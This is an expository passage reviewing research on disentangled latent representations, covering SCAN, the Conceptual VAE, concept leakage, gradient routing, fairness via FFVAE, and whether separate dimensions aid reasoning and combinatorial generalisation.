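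In the main test, SCAN drew codes from each concept, and the beta-VAE's decoder turned them into pictures. A separate classifier then identified the factors in each picture. Accuracy is the average share of described factors that the classifier found. A colour counted as found if it was among the classifier's top three guesses. Random pictures would score roughly 0.22. The diversity score measures how far the factors the concept leaves out are from an even spread, so lower is better. For example, pictures of a blue suitcase should show walls and floors of every colour.

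| Version | Accuracy on new descriptions | Diversity score |
|---|---|---|
| SCAN, beta 53 | 0.79 | 1.08 |
| Entangled code, beta 20 | 0.42 | 3.98 |
| Entangled code, beta 1 | 0.36 | 1.22 |
| Entangled code, beta 0.1 | 0.26 | 1.23 |
| SCAN with reverse KL | 0.81 | 9.20 |

The reverse-KL version was slightly more accurate than SCAN, but its diversity score was more than eight times as high (a higher score means less variety). It had learned what each concept includes without learning to drop the rest, so its pictures of a concept kept repeating the same irrelevant details.

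The diversity scores of the entangled versions are less informative. When the classifier can't recognise what is in a picture, its guesses spread evenly over the possible values, so bad pictures look diverse.

SCAN also outperformed two models that learn a joint code for pictures and words. JMVAE had an accuracy of 0.68 and a diversity score of 2.87, and TrELBO had 0.69 and 6.86.

### Why entangled codes do worse

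The mixed code from earlier sections, which replaces object colour and wall colour with p and q, shows how entanglement could damage a concept. Suppose the concept of a red wall has a wall-colour variance of 0.04 and an object-colour variance of 1. Then p and q each have a variance of 0.52, about halfway between a kept dimension and a dropped one. SCAN draws p and q independently, so the wall colours in its pictures have a standard deviation of 0.72 instead of 0.2, and many of the walls are not red. The object colours also have a standard deviation of 0.72, instead of 1. Higgins and colleagues similarly explain that mixing relevant and irrelevant factors leads SCAN to treat every dimension as irrelevant.

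The comparison changes more than the choice of axes, because lowering beta also lets the code keep more information and puts less pressure on it to stay near the prior. The network with a beta of 0.1 reconstructed pictures well but generated worse ones from random codes. Since SCAN fills in dropped dimensions from the prior, the decoder may have received codes unlike those it was trained on, which could explain some of the low accuracy.

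A smaller experiment on dSprites has the same problem in an extreme form. SCAN learned concepts such as "left" and "large top" from less than 0.01% of the images. With a beta of 12, it drew shapes that closely matched real examples in size and position, but with a beta of 0 it drew nothing meaningful, even though the underlying network reconstructed images almost perfectly. A beta of 0 removes the KL penalty, so nothing makes the codes resemble the prior that SCAN uses to fill in missing values.

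A cleaner test would rotate the codes of the beta-53 network and repeat only the second stage of training. Rotation preserves the information and the prior, so any loss of accuracy would come from the change of axes. Repeating each setting with several random seeds would also help. Higgins and colleagues report a single figure for each beta, although Locatello and colleagues' comparison showed how much disentanglement depends on the seed.

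### Recombining concepts

Higgins and colleagues trained another module to carry out SCAN's AND, IN COMMON and IGNORE operators. For each latent dimension, it takes the means and standard deviations of two concepts and outputs a new mean and standard deviation. It learned from ten instructions per operator and 20 pictures per instruction. When SCAN formed the 50 test concepts by recombining others, its accuracy was again 0.79. Accuracy fell from 0.42 to 0.32 for the entangled version with a beta of 20, and from 0.69 to 0.37 for TrELBO.

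The module handles one dimension at a time, so it cannot undo a rotation that mixes two features. Its success with the beta-53 network is therefore good evidence that the network had largely separated the features, at least in this room.

Taking a weighted sum or mean of the two concepts' Gaussians worked less well than the learned module, with an accuracy of 0.54 and a diversity score of 2.03, compared with the module's 0.79 and 1.05. For example, to combine "red wall" AND "suitcase", "red wall" might have a mean of 1.5 and a standard deviation of 0.2 on the wall-colour dimension, while "suitcase" has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Averaging them gives 0.75 and 0.6, which represents neither a red wall nor an unspecified wall colour. Clark and colleagues' meet and join keep or drop each dimension outright, so this result does not count against them.

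SCAN can also learn a new word from instructions, without any pictures of what the word describes. DeepMind (2017) gives the example of a "woog", defined as a green object in a yellow room with a pink floor, which SCAN could then draw.

### What SCAN needed from its beta-VAE

SCAN's results come from a modified beta-VAE. With the ordinary reconstruction loss, the model lost small but important details, so Higgins and colleagues trained a separate autoencoder to fill in masked parts of each picture and compared pictures by the features it computed.

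Higgins and colleagues also had to convert the pictures from RGB, which records amounts of red, green and blue, to HSV, which records hue, saturation and brightness. The beta-VAE separated colours poorly in RGB, because a smooth change of hue changes the amounts of red, green and blue unevenly, but it separated them successfully in HSV. Although the first stage used no labels, this choice of format relied on human knowledge about colour.

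Each colour still took two dimensions, one for hue and one for brightness, so a system must drop a two-dimensional subspace to drop wall colour, as Clark and colleagues allow. Hue is also circular, while a latent dimension is a line. The network reconstructed some red floors as magenta, which led Higgins and colleagues to suspect that these two hues, though neighbours on the circle, ended up at opposite ends of the line. A single Gaussian wide enough to cover both would also cover every hue between them on the line, including green and blue.

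Photographs of celebrities were harder. The dataset, CelebA, labels 40 attributes, but the beta-VAE had found no dimension for some of them, such as sideburns. If an attribute matches no dimension, its concept stays at the prior in all of them and covers every face. SCAN also learned to associate "attractive" with young white women. SCAN keeps whatever a concept's examples share, so it can't distinguish the meaning of a word from a bias in how people applied it.

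### Dimensions assigned by labels

In the Conceptual VAE, Shaikh and colleagues assign one dimension each to colour, size, shape and position instead of having the model discover them, and add two "slack" dimensions for anything else. Each word has its own Gaussian on the relevant dimension. For example, blue has a learned mean of −0.77, green −0.08 and red 0.83. For a picture of a small red circle, the KL penalty compares the code with the Gaussians for "small", "red" and "circle" instead of a standard Gaussian prior.

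They trained the model on 3,000 images of coloured shapes. To classify a new image, they compared its posterior on each dimension with the Gaussians for the possible words and chose the word whose Gaussian was closest. This method correctly identified colour and shape in all 300 test images, size in 99% and position in 97%.

Shaikh and colleagues use the label "any" for an unspecified feature, so a green circle of unknown size and position is (green, any, circle, any). The model represents each dimension marked "any" with an equal mixture of the Gaussians for all of that feature's words. This improves on sampling the value from a standard Gaussian, at least for features with a few distinct values. With the learned colours above, about half of the draws from a standard Gaussian would be more than two standard deviations from each of blue, green and red.

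The "any" label also let the model learn from incomplete descriptions. When each training image had only one label, accuracy was still 100% for colour and shape, 95% for size and 92% for position. This took 12,000 training images and extra weight on the one label.

The separation was imperfect. One slack dimension contained some information about size, so deleting the size dimension would not fully remove size from the code. The standard deviations also contained some information, including traces of size on the colour dimension. Shaikh and colleagues saw these leaks in plots but did not measure them. Their classifier tests whether a dimension contains its own feature, but not whether it also contains others.

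A version of the model trained on seven colours ordered them as blue, indigo, violet, red, orange, yellow and green, without any information about which colours were neighbours. Similar colours therefore had similar codes, as a meet requires.

Shaikh and colleagues doubt that this much supervision would scale to realistic images and suggest combining their model with a beta-VAE that learns the dimensions itself. *From Conceptual Spaces to Quantum Concepts* (2024) later presented the Conceptual VAE as one implementation of a general mathematical framework for conceptual spaces.

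### Labelled dimensions that carry other information

A concept bottleneck model first predicts a set of labelled concepts and then bases its final decision on those predictions. *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (Almudévar, Hernández-Lobato and Ortega, 2025) explains that the labels guarantee only that each dimension contains enough information to predict its concept. The dimension may also contain other information, and in the worst case it could encode the entire input.

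Researchers call the extra information leakage. In an example from *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025), a model encodes the name of a basketball team in its dimension for "young" because the name helps it predict the label "male". Leakage like this does not make the predictions worse, so it can be hard to notice. *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (2026) calls it task leakage and defines it as follows, where Cᵢ is the true concept, Ĉᵢ is the model's representation of it and Y is the label the model has to predict:

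I(Ĉᵢ; Y) > I(Cᵢ; Y)

The representation contains more information about the label than the concept itself does, so dropping the dimension for "young" would also remove information about basketball teams.

Almudévar and colleagues add a penalty on any information in a dimension beyond its concept. They fix a value for each label in advance, such as 3 when a yes-or-no concept is present and −3 when it is absent, and penalise the KL divergence of the encoder's posterior from a Gaussian centred on that value. A beta-VAE's penalty applies to all information, which is why the wall-colour dimension in the first worked example had a penalty of 2.25 nats. If the Gaussian for red walls matched the posterior, the new penalty would be zero. The Conceptual VAE's penalty is similar, but the model learns its Gaussians during training. This kind of penalty also discourages differences within a label, such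 as between two shades of red, so the labels have to be as fine as the distinctions that later concepts will need.

### Leakage on unfamiliar images

Marconato, Passerini and Teso (2022) combine a beta-VAE with concept labels in *GlanceNets*. Their model, the GlanceNet, divides its code into labelled dimensions and "opaque" ones. The decoder uses both, but the classifier drops the opaque dimensions and uses only the labelled ones. They scored how well the labelled dimensions matched the true factors, using a version of the DCI disentanglement score. GlanceNets outscored concept bottleneck models in 13 of 15 comparisons.

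They then tested for leakage on handwritten digits. They trained each model only on 4s and 5s, with one dimension for each, and used those two dimensions to classify the other digits as odd or even. If the dimensions contained only "4" and "5", accuracy should have been about 50%. The leakage score is twice the distance from 50%, so 64% accuracy counts as 28% leakage.

In a second experiment, the labelled dimensions encoded the shape, size and rotation of objects whose position barely varied during training. Marconato and colleagues then varied the position and tested whether they could infer it from those dimensions.

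| Model | Leakage, digits | Leakage, position |
|---|---|---|
| Concept bottleneck model | about 28% | 80% |
| GlanceNet without rejection | about 30% | 98% |
| Full GlanceNet | about 2% | negligible |

The full GlanceNet rejects an image as unlike its training data if the image's code is too far from the centre of every known class or if the reconstruction error is too high. Marconato and colleagues gave each rejected image a random label. About 85% of the unfamiliar digits received one, which on its own would cut a leakage of 30% to about 4.5%. The low leakage score therefore shows that the model usually rejected unfamiliar images, not that their codes contained no extra information.

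Marconato and colleagues conclude that disentanglement alone does not prevent leakage. The experiment on position shows how leakage can affect a concept formed by dropping dimensions. If position hardly varies in training, the model does not learn to keep the dimensions for shape, size and rotation constant when position changes. If position later starts to vary, those dimensions may change with it, and a concept that specifies only shape will then depend on where the object is.

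Rejecting unfamiliar images avoids this mistake, but then the system can't form concepts from them. *Interpretability is in the Mind of the Beholder* (2023) adds that GlanceNets need a moderate but significant number of labels.

### A dimension for each digit

Labels can also determine which part of a network learns from each image. Gradients indicate how to adjust each part of the network to reduce its error. During training, gradient routing blocks some of these adjustments depending on the image's label.

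The blog post *creating interpretable latent spaces with gradient routing* applies gradient routing to a VAE with ten latent dimensions, trained on images of handwritten digits. The decoder receives all ten values, but for an image of a 7, only the dimension assigned to 7 passes gradients back to the encoder. After training, the dimension with the largest value was the one assigned to the correct digit in 92.58% of images. The reconstructions were poor, which the post attributes partly to the small latent space and the simple network. One commenter objected that the labels had imposed the structure that the experiment then found. The author replied that the loss function does not use the labels, though the program needs them to choose which gradients to block.

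The 92.58% figure measures only which dimension is largest, not what would remain after deleting one. Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024) ran a deletion test in *Gradient Routing*, using an ordinary autoencoder with a code of 32 numbers. They routed the digits 0 to 4 to one half of the code and 5 to 9 to the other. They kept only the second half and trained a new decoder to reconstruct every digit from it. A high error on 0 to 4 means this half contains little information about those digits.

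| How the autoencoder was trained | Error on 0–4 | Error on 5–9 |
|---|---|---|
| Routing, with penalties on the code | 0.32 | 0.08 |
| Routing, no penalties, a separate decoder for each group | 0.09 | 0.08 |
| No routing, with penalties | 0.13 | 0.13 |
| No routing, no penalties, trained only on 5–9 | 0.08 | 0.08 |

The last row shows a risk for any method that drops dimensions. This autoencoder never trained on 0 to 4, yet its code contained enough information to reconstruct them as well as the digits it had trained on. The strokes that make up a 5 or a 9 can also describe a 2. Cloud and colleagues needed a heavy penalty on large values in the code to separate the groups, a division they call "unnatural".

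Every room has a wall colour, so dropping the dimension for wall colour gives a concept that covers rooms with walls of any colour. Dropping a dimension for the digit 7, however, removes the model's ability to represent one kind of image, which is closer to forgetting than to abstraction.

### Removing sensitive attributes

A fair prediction may need to ignore a sensitive attribute such as race or sex, which is a practical reason to drop dimensions. *Flexibly Fair Representation Learning by Disentanglement* (Creager, Madras and colleagues, 2019) introduces FFVAE, a VAE whose code has one dimension for each sensitive attribute and a group of dimensions for everything else. Training optimises each sensitive dimension to predict its attribute, and penalises total correlation between the sensitive dimensions and the rest of the code. FFVAE requires attribute labels only during training. Afterwards,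 a user can delete one or more sensitive dimensions and train a classifier on what remains.

Creager and colleagues measured unfairness by the difference in positive predictions between two groups:

Δ = |P(positive | group 1) − P(positive | group 0)|

They tested this on a version of dSprites in which shape was correlated with horizontal position. The task was to predict position without favouring any shape. For comparison, they trained a beta-VAE and a FactorVAE and removed the latent dimension most correlated with shape from each. This comparison directly tests dropping a dimension that a network found without labels. Removing the dimension worked poorly, reducing Δ by no more than about 0.05 in either model, whereas FFVAE almost eliminated Δ with very little loss of accuracy.

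They also trained a new classifier to recover shape from the rest of the code after deleting the shape dimension. The more weight training had given to predicting shape from the sensitive dimension, the worse this classifier did. It even did worse than a classifier given the true values of all the other factors, which partly predict shape because of the correlation. This suggests that FFVAE had also removed some information about position.

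Fairness in this sense requires such a loss, because accurate predictions of position would differ between shapes. But the loss can harm a concept, as in the earlier example, where a height-adjusted measure replaced foot size and hid the fact that two people had the same foot size.

*On the Fairness of Disentangled Representations* (2019) found that greater disentanglement was consistently associated with fairer predictions across many representations and datasets. This correlation is encouraging, but it does not show that deleting a particular dimension removes an attribute.

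FFVAE's advantage was smaller on real data. Creager and colleagues used statistics on 1,994 neighbourhoods to predict violent crime while ignoring combinations of three attributes, one of which was the share of Black residents. FFVAE was generally more accurate than the other methods at a given level of fairness, but not for every combination. They also predicted heavy makeup in photographs of celebrities while ignoring combinations of sex, glasses and weight, and neither FFVAE nor beta-VAE was consistently better.

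The results on photographs also depended on the noise in the code. Creager and colleagues trained their classifiers on codes sampled from the posterior. When they used the posterior means instead, the predictions became more accurate but much less fair. Even after the sensitive dimensions were dropped, the means still carried information related to the sensitive attributes, which the noise had partly masked.

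## Whether separate dimensions help reasoning and generalisation

If dropping dimensions yields useful concepts, separate dimensions should help a learner ignore irrelevant features. The learner should need fewer examples to work out which features matter, and should recognise familiar features in new combinations. Experiments only partly support the first prediction and mostly contradict the second. Other networks generalise well even though their individual units mix several features.

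### Puzzles about shared features

Raven's Progressive Matrices is an intelligence test that uses three-by-three grids of pictures with the last picture missing. The test-taker works out the rule behind the grid and picks the missing picture from a set of answers. *Are Disentangled Representations Helpful for Abstract Visual Reasoning?* (van Steenkiste, Schmidhuber and colleagues, 2019) tests whether disentangled codes help with such puzzles, using puzzles generated from 3D Shapes and a coloured version of dSprites. In each row, between one and three factors stay the same and the others vary. For example, the first row might contain three rooms with red walls, the second three rooms with green walls, and the third two rooms with blue walls and a gap. Only one of the six answers fits the rule.

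Solving such a puzzle is much like taking a meet, which for the first row keeps wall colour and drops whatever varies. A learner with one dimension per factor can find the rule by checking which numbers stay the same along a row, whereas one with the mixed code must first work out how to combine p and q.

Van Steenkiste and colleagues trained 360 networks without labels, using beta-VAE and its relatives, and then froze them. For each one, they trained ten reasoning networks, which compare the pictures' codes in pairs and score each answer. Each reasoning network trained for 100,000 steps, with 32 new puzzles at each step, so it could not succeed by memorising puzzles.

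During the first 20,000 steps, or 640,000 puzzles, reasoning networks with more disentangled codes were more accurate. The scores that best predicted accuracy mainly measure modularity, which is whether each dimension carries only one factor. The mutual information gap, which mainly measures compactness, or whether each factor has only one dimension, was a weaker predictor. This is consistent with modularity mattering more than compactness for dropping dimensions. By 100,000 steps, disentanglement was no longer strongly related to accuracy, probably because the networks had trained on enough puzzles to learn to use entangled codes.

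The more disentangled codes might simply have contained more information. Van Steenkiste and colleagues checked this using reconstruction error, since a decoder can rebuild only what the code preserves. Most reconstructions were good, and early in training, reconstruction error was a much weaker predictor of accuracy than disentanglement. By the end of training, reconstruction error was the better predictor, although lower error brought little further benefit among the most accurate half of the models.

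This control has a weakness, because a code can lose the shape of a small object with little effect on reconstruction error, and that code is then useless for a puzzle about shape.

### Codes matched for information

In *Revisiting Disentanglement in Downstream Tasks* (2024), Nai, Wen and colleagues used a different control. They measured informativeness, their term for how accurately a linear classifier could identify the factors from the code. They argue that the 2019 study underestimated this accuracy and so overestimated the importance of disentanglement.

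They also added 360 codes from BYOL, a method that alters each image in two ways and trains a network to give both versions similar codes. BYOL's training objective has no term that encourages separate dimensions. For every code, they trained five reasoning networks of the earlier kind and five transformers, 7,200 networks in total. The table compares the best code from each family, with its disentanglement score in brackets.

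| Images | Reasoning network | Best VAE code | Best BYOL code |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3D Shapes | Pairwise comparison | 84.8% (0.60) | 87.1% (0.13) |
| 3D Shapes | Transformer | 87.0% (0.68) | 88.0% (0.12) |
| Coloured dSprites | Pairwise comparison | 68.7% (0.29) | 72.2% (0.13) |
| Coloured dSprites | Transformer | 66.4% (0.29) | 78.1% (0.13) |

The best BYOL codes were far less disentangled, but reasoning networks trained on them were at least as accurate and, on 3D Shapes, learned about as fast. Three of the four differences in accuracy are no larger than expected from the variation between networks trained on the same code. The exception is the transformer on dSprites, where BYOL led by almost 12 percentage points.

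Comparing the best codes does not separate the effect of disentanglement from that of informativeness, so Nai and colleagues also compared each VAE code with the five others closest to it in linear accuracy. They subtracted the average disentanglement score of those five from the code's own score, so a positive result means that the code is more disentangled than similarly informative ones. The next table gives rank correlations with accuracy on the 3D Shapes puzzles for the pairwise reasoning networks, where 1 means that two rankings agree perfectly and 0 means that they are unrelated. The FactorVAE score measures whether one dimension stays constant when one factor does.

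| Training steps | Linear accuracy | FactorVAE score | FactorVAE score, matched | DCI disentanglement | DCI disentanglement, matched |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.57 | 0.56 | 0.26 | 0.34 | 0.19 |
| 2,000 | 0.87 | 0.65 | 0.19 | 0.30 | 0.08 |
| 5,000 | 0.91 | 0.62 | 0.10 | 0.19 | −0.04 |
| 10,000 | 0.86 | 0.57 | 0.10 | 0.13 | −0.08 |

Matching removed most of the apparent benefit, leaving a modest advantage in the first 2,000 steps, or 64,000 puzzles. Nai and colleagues conclude that disentangled codes did well in earlier work mainly because they also tended to be informative. They found the same pattern when the task was to make fair predictions.

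But Nai and colleagues' measure of information also partly measures separability. A linear classifier succeeds only if the code stores a factor in a linearly accessible form, whereas reconstruction error does not depend on the form. The mixed code would do as well as the aligned one on their measure, because a linear formula recovers each colour from p and q. Matching codes for linear accuracy therefore holds one kind of separability constant and tests whether aligning factors with the axes adds any benefit.

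The two studies are compatible on this reading. How a code stores information affects how quickly a learner can use it, but most of the benefit seems to come from making factors easy to read rather than from giving each one its own dimension. But both studies compare networks that differ in many ways. A more direct test, as with SCAN, would be to rotate a disentangled code before training the second network.

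### New combinations of known features

Suppose a system has seen squares only on the left of a picture, but ellipses and hearts everywhere. Its concept of a square leaves position unspecified, so it should also cover squares on the right. Using familiar features in a new combination is called combinatorial generalisation. Clark and colleagues' account relies on this generalisation to allow concepts such as PINK ELEPHANT.

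Montero, Ludwig and colleagues (2021), in *The Role of Disentanglement in Generalisation*, tested whether disentanglement helps. They trained ordinary VAEs, beta-VAEs with beta at 8 and 12, and FactorVAEs with three penalty strengths, leaving some combinations out of the training images. They then asked the networks to reconstruct the missing images. On dSprites, there were three tests:

| Images missing from training | Result |
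|---|---|
| Small ellipses near one corner, within one range of angles | All models succeeded |
| All squares on the right half | All models failed |
| All shapes on the right half | All models failed |

The first test is easy because the training images include very similar ones, such as the same ellipses at slightly different angles. The last is arguably unfair because no recombination of known values can produce a position that never occurred in training. The squares are the best test of a concept that drops position, because both squares and positions in the right half of the picture appeared in training.

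The degree of disentanglement affected how a model failed, but not whether it passed. Entangled models tended to produce a blob in the right place. More disentangled ones produced a clear shape in the right place, but it was the shape most similar to the correct one among those that had appeared there in training. Even on the easy test, the entangled models often reconstructed the images better, while a beta-VAE with beta at 12 tended to turn small ellipses into circles.

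None of these networks was perfectly disentangled, so Montero and colleagues also trained a decoder that took the true factors as input. It still could not draw the missing squares. Separate dimensions for shape and position are therefore not enough for a decoder to learn how the two combine.

### Encoder errors and decoder errors

A bad reconstruction can come from an error in the encoder or the decoder. In an encoder error, the encoder gives the new image the wrong code, such as the code of an ellipse for a square on the right. In a decoder error, the code is right but the decoder produces the wrong image. The difference matters for concepts because a system with only a decoder error could still recognise a square on the right, even though it could not generate an image of one. With an encoder error, it would fail to recognise the square.

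To find out which was to blame, Montero, Bowers and colleagues, in *Lost in Latent Space*, needed already well-disentangled networks. They gave each network two images and an instruction to replace one factor of the first image with the value from the second, for example to change a heart into an ellipse while keeping its position. This provides more information than a standard beta-VAE receives, and the best networks reached alignment scores above 0.95 out of 1.

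The training images again left out squares on the right half of dSprites. The other tests left out pill-shaped objects in half of the colours of 3D Shapes and cylinders in half of the vertical positions of the robot-arm images. All the networks had trouble with the missing combinations, partly because of their encoders. On dSprites and 3D Shapes, the codes of new images shifted towards those of images seen in training. The shift was milder for the robot arm, but the codes became more variable. Most errors concerned shape, while position and colour were usually correct.

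Watters and colleagues reported success with a decoder that receives pixel coordinates. Montero and colleagues reproduced this result on pictures of circles, leaving the middle of the picture empty during training. They then trained on triangles and squares, leaving out only the squares in the middle. The network had now seen triangles in the middle, which should have made the test easier, but it failed.

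They also removed the decoder and trained encoders to output the true value of each factor. These encoders had one output per factor by design and made similar mistakes on the missing combinations.

This is a serious problem for forming abstractions by dropping dimensions. If we form the concept of a square from examples on the left, keeping the shape dimension and dropping position, the concept excludes a square on the right because its shape value is close to an ellipse's. The meet of a square on the left and one on the right would also lose their shared shape. A high disentanglement score on familiar combinations therefore does not guarantee that a dimension keeps its meaning in new ones.

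The same networks succeeded when the missing combinations involved factors that affect different parts of the image. They could reconstruct a new pairing of floor colour and wall colour, or a familiar shape against a background colour it had never appeared with. Montero and colleagues call such factors non-interactive. A network can handle them by learning one rule for the floor's pixels and another for the wall's. Shape and position are interactive because both affect the same pixels, so the network has to learn how they combine.

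A model with separate discrete and continuous dimensions also failed on dSprites, which suggests that the failures weren't simply due to shape being a discrete factor. Another model, designed to represent transformations, succeeded with floor and wall colours on 3D Shapes but failed when the factors in the missing combination interacted.

The toy room is a favourable example because the floor, wall and object mostly occupy different pixels, which may partly explain SCAN's success with new descriptions of rooms. But an object's identity and colour do interact, so success with a new pairing of floor and wall is little evidence that a system could recognise a suitcase in a colour it had seen only on hats.

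In *Disentangling Generativity in Visual Cognition*, Campbell and Rogers (2020) asked whether producing new images requires separate features. They trained beta-VAEs and ordinary autoencoders on pictures of one object that varied in shape, size, location and colour. From just 2,000 images, some of the ordinary autoencoders learned to reconstruct about 43 trillion almost perfectly. But beta-VAEs with a strong constraint could not reconstruct combinations missing from training, such as blue circles. This agrees with Montero and colleagues' results, since colour and shape affect the same pixels.

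The first result is good evidence that a network can reconstruct a vast range of new images without a KL penalty. It is weaker evidence that the network learns concepts, because an autoencoder can reconstruct an image by encoding its visual details without storing shape or colour in a form that another system could use.

### Generalising from half of the possibilities

Johnston and Fusi's idea of an abstract code can be used to test whether a representation has a usable form without requiring one dimension per factor. For both of their measures, they train a simple readout on one half of the possible factor values and test it on the other half.

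1. In classifier generalisation, a random boundary divides the space of factors into a training half and a test half. A second boundary, at right angles to the first, defines two categories. A linear classifier learns the categories from the training half, and the score is its accuracy on the test half, where guessing would give 50%.
2. In regression generalisation, a linear formula learns to predict the factors' exact values from the training half. The score on the test half is r² = 1 − (mean squared error / variance). It is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for a formula that always predicts the average.

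These tests are stricter than Nai and colleagues' linear accuracy. For example, the earlier code with one number for each kind of berry has perfect linear accuracy but would fail classifier generalisation. Regression generalisation is stricter than classifier generalisation, because a code can keep each stimulus on the same side of a boundary but distort the distances.

Johnston and Fusi began with five factors and scrambled them into a code of 500 units, with only about 4% of the units responding to any one stimulus. Readouts trained on half of this code generalised poorly. Johnston and Fusi then trained a second network, which took the scrambled code as input, to perform several yes-or-no tasks at once. Each task divided the space of factors with a random flat boundary. For example, if the factors described a room, one task might be to judge whether the wall's brightness plus half the object's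 brightness exceeds some value.

With one task, the network's internal code collapsed onto a single line, which kept little except the answer. With eight tasks, classifier generalisation exceeded 90%, and with nine, regression generalisation exceeded 0.8. The network had therefore recovered approximate values for the factors, although it was trained only on yes-or-no answers. It could also learn a new task from a few examples almost as well as a classifier given the true factors.

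The explanation lies in how the answers overlap. For two tasks whose boundaries meet at an angle θ, in radians, the correlation between the answers is:

correlation = 1 − 2θ/π

At 60 degrees, the two answers agree for two-thirds of stimuli and have a correlation of 1/3. When there are more tasks than factors, many answers have to be correlated like this, so most of their variation fits into about as many dimensions as there are factors. Training strengthens the part of the code that produces these answers, and this part is close to a linear copy of the factors.

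The tasks have to depend on the factors in a fairly simple way. Johnston and Fusi also divided the space of factors into a grid and assigned each cell to a category at random. Networks trained only on these grid tasks did not develop an abstract code. But when training also included 15 of the original tasks, the code remained strongly abstract even with more than 45 grid tasks.

The method also worked with reinforcement learning, in which the network receives rewards instead of correct answers, and with images of shapes and chairs. A network trained to recognise objects processed the images first. On these processed images, classifier generalisation was strong and regression generalisation was moderately high. Johnston and Fusi also tested the multi-task network on shapes and chairs it had never seen. Its code for position and size was still fully abstract for the shapes but only partly abstract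 for the chairs.

### The comparison with beta-VAE

A 2021 preprint of the same work compares the multi-task network with a beta-VAE. In the first comparison, Johnston and Fusi used two factors and input units that each respond only to a small region of the factors' possible values, as many neurons in early sensory areas do. With eight tasks, the multi-task network's classifier generalisation came close to the maximum, while the beta-VAE's stayed below 90% at every value of beta they tried. The beta-VAE's code also kept much of the input's curved structure. Neither network scored highly on regression generalisation. In the published paper, which used five factors and a deeper network, multi-task training produced a fully abstract code from this kind of input.

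The second comparison used dSprites. Johnston and Fusi trained the multi-task network on 50 tasks and also had it reconstruct the images. It scored higher than the beta-VAE on both measures, though both codes were more abstract than the pixels. They then used two of the three shapes to find the direction that represents size, and moved the code of the third shape along it. Both networks produced images of larger objects, but the multi-task network preserved the third shape, while the beta-VAE's images had no distinct shape.

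Johnston and Fusi acknowledge that the multi-task network had a large advantage in these comparisons because its tasks gave it information about the factors. The dSprites comparison also set beta to 1, which makes the beta-VAE an ordinary VAE, so the results do not show how well a higher beta would have separated the factors. The first comparison did vary beta, and Johnston and Fusi report that other beta-VAE architectures did no better.

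A beta-VAE has the advantage when no suitable tasks are available, because it needs only images. The multi-task network develops an abstract code only for the factors its tasks require. When the tasks in the preprint depended on three of five factors, the network developed an abstract code for those three but not the other two.

### Tasks with noisy evidence

*Disentangling Representations through Multi-Task Learning* (Vafidis, Bhargava and Rangel, 2024) extends this result to networks that gather evidence over time. Each network receives a series of noisy observations of the same stimulus and has to judge, for each of several boundaries, which side the stimulus lies on. The theory assumes an ideal network that gives the correct probability for every answer.

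These probabilities show how far the best estimate of a factor is from each boundary. Suppose that after several observations the remaining uncertainty about a factor has a standard deviation of 0.1. An 84% probability that the factor exceeds a boundary then places the best estimate 0.1 above it, and a 98% probability places it about 0.2 above. If there are two factors, the distances from two boundaries that cross determine both estimates. In general, there must be at least as many tasks as factors, and every direction must be tested by at least one boundary. Vafidis and colleagues prove that an ideal network must then encode the best estimate of every factor. With standard output functions, a linear formula can recover close approximations of these estimates.

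The proof requires noise because without it, the correct probabilities would all be 0 or 1, and a stimulus close to a boundary would get the same answer as one far away. In the experiments, more noise during training led to better generalisation. Networks trained on three tasks with more noise could match networks trained on twelve with less.

To test the theory, Vafidis and colleagues trained recurrent networks, which update an internal state with each observation, on stimuli with two factors. They fitted a linear readout on three quarters of the factor space and tested it on the remaining quarter. The median r² was 0.96, compared with 0.97 for a readout trained on the whole space. Transformers generalised almost perfectly whenever there were at least as many tasks as factors.

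In both kinds of network, individual units responded to both factors, so scores based on one factor per unit could rate these codes as entangled even though the factors are easy to read out. In transformers, the directions used to read out different factors were also close to perpendicular once there were as many tasks as factors, while recurrent networks needed more tasks. Perpendicular directions matter for dropping features because, if the code carries only the factors, deleting one of these directions removes that factor and leaves the others intact. This was not true of the earlier example with z₁ = c and z₂ = c + w.

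### What a system needs in place of aligned axes

These networks are strong evidence against the claim that generalisation requires a separate latent dimension for each factor. A readout for colour can work across all shapes even when every unit mixes colour and shape. This evidence doesn't undermine the limited form of the first premise, because that form applies only to systems that form concepts by dropping coordinates.

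Even so, multi-task training does not provide everything needed for a meet. Both of Johnston and Fusi's measures use the true factors to train the readout. The tasks use random boundaries, which favour wall brightness no more than a mixture of wall and object brightness. After training, the network's code may represent both features linearly, but nothing in the code identifies which direction corresponds to which feature.

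Finding the directions may not take many labels. If a code varied along exactly five directions and was an exact linear function of five factors, six suitably varied examples with known factor values would be enough to find every direction. Real codes are noisier and only approximately linear, so they would need more. Single-factor tasks could also provide the directions. For example, the boundary that separates bright walls from dark ones gives the direction for wall brightness.

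Learning from tasks also changes which features are available for concepts. A multi-task network favours features its tasks depend on, so it could represent the small light switch that a beta-VAE might ignore. But a network whose tasks never involved the colour of the floor might not store that colour in a form that a later concept could keep or drop.
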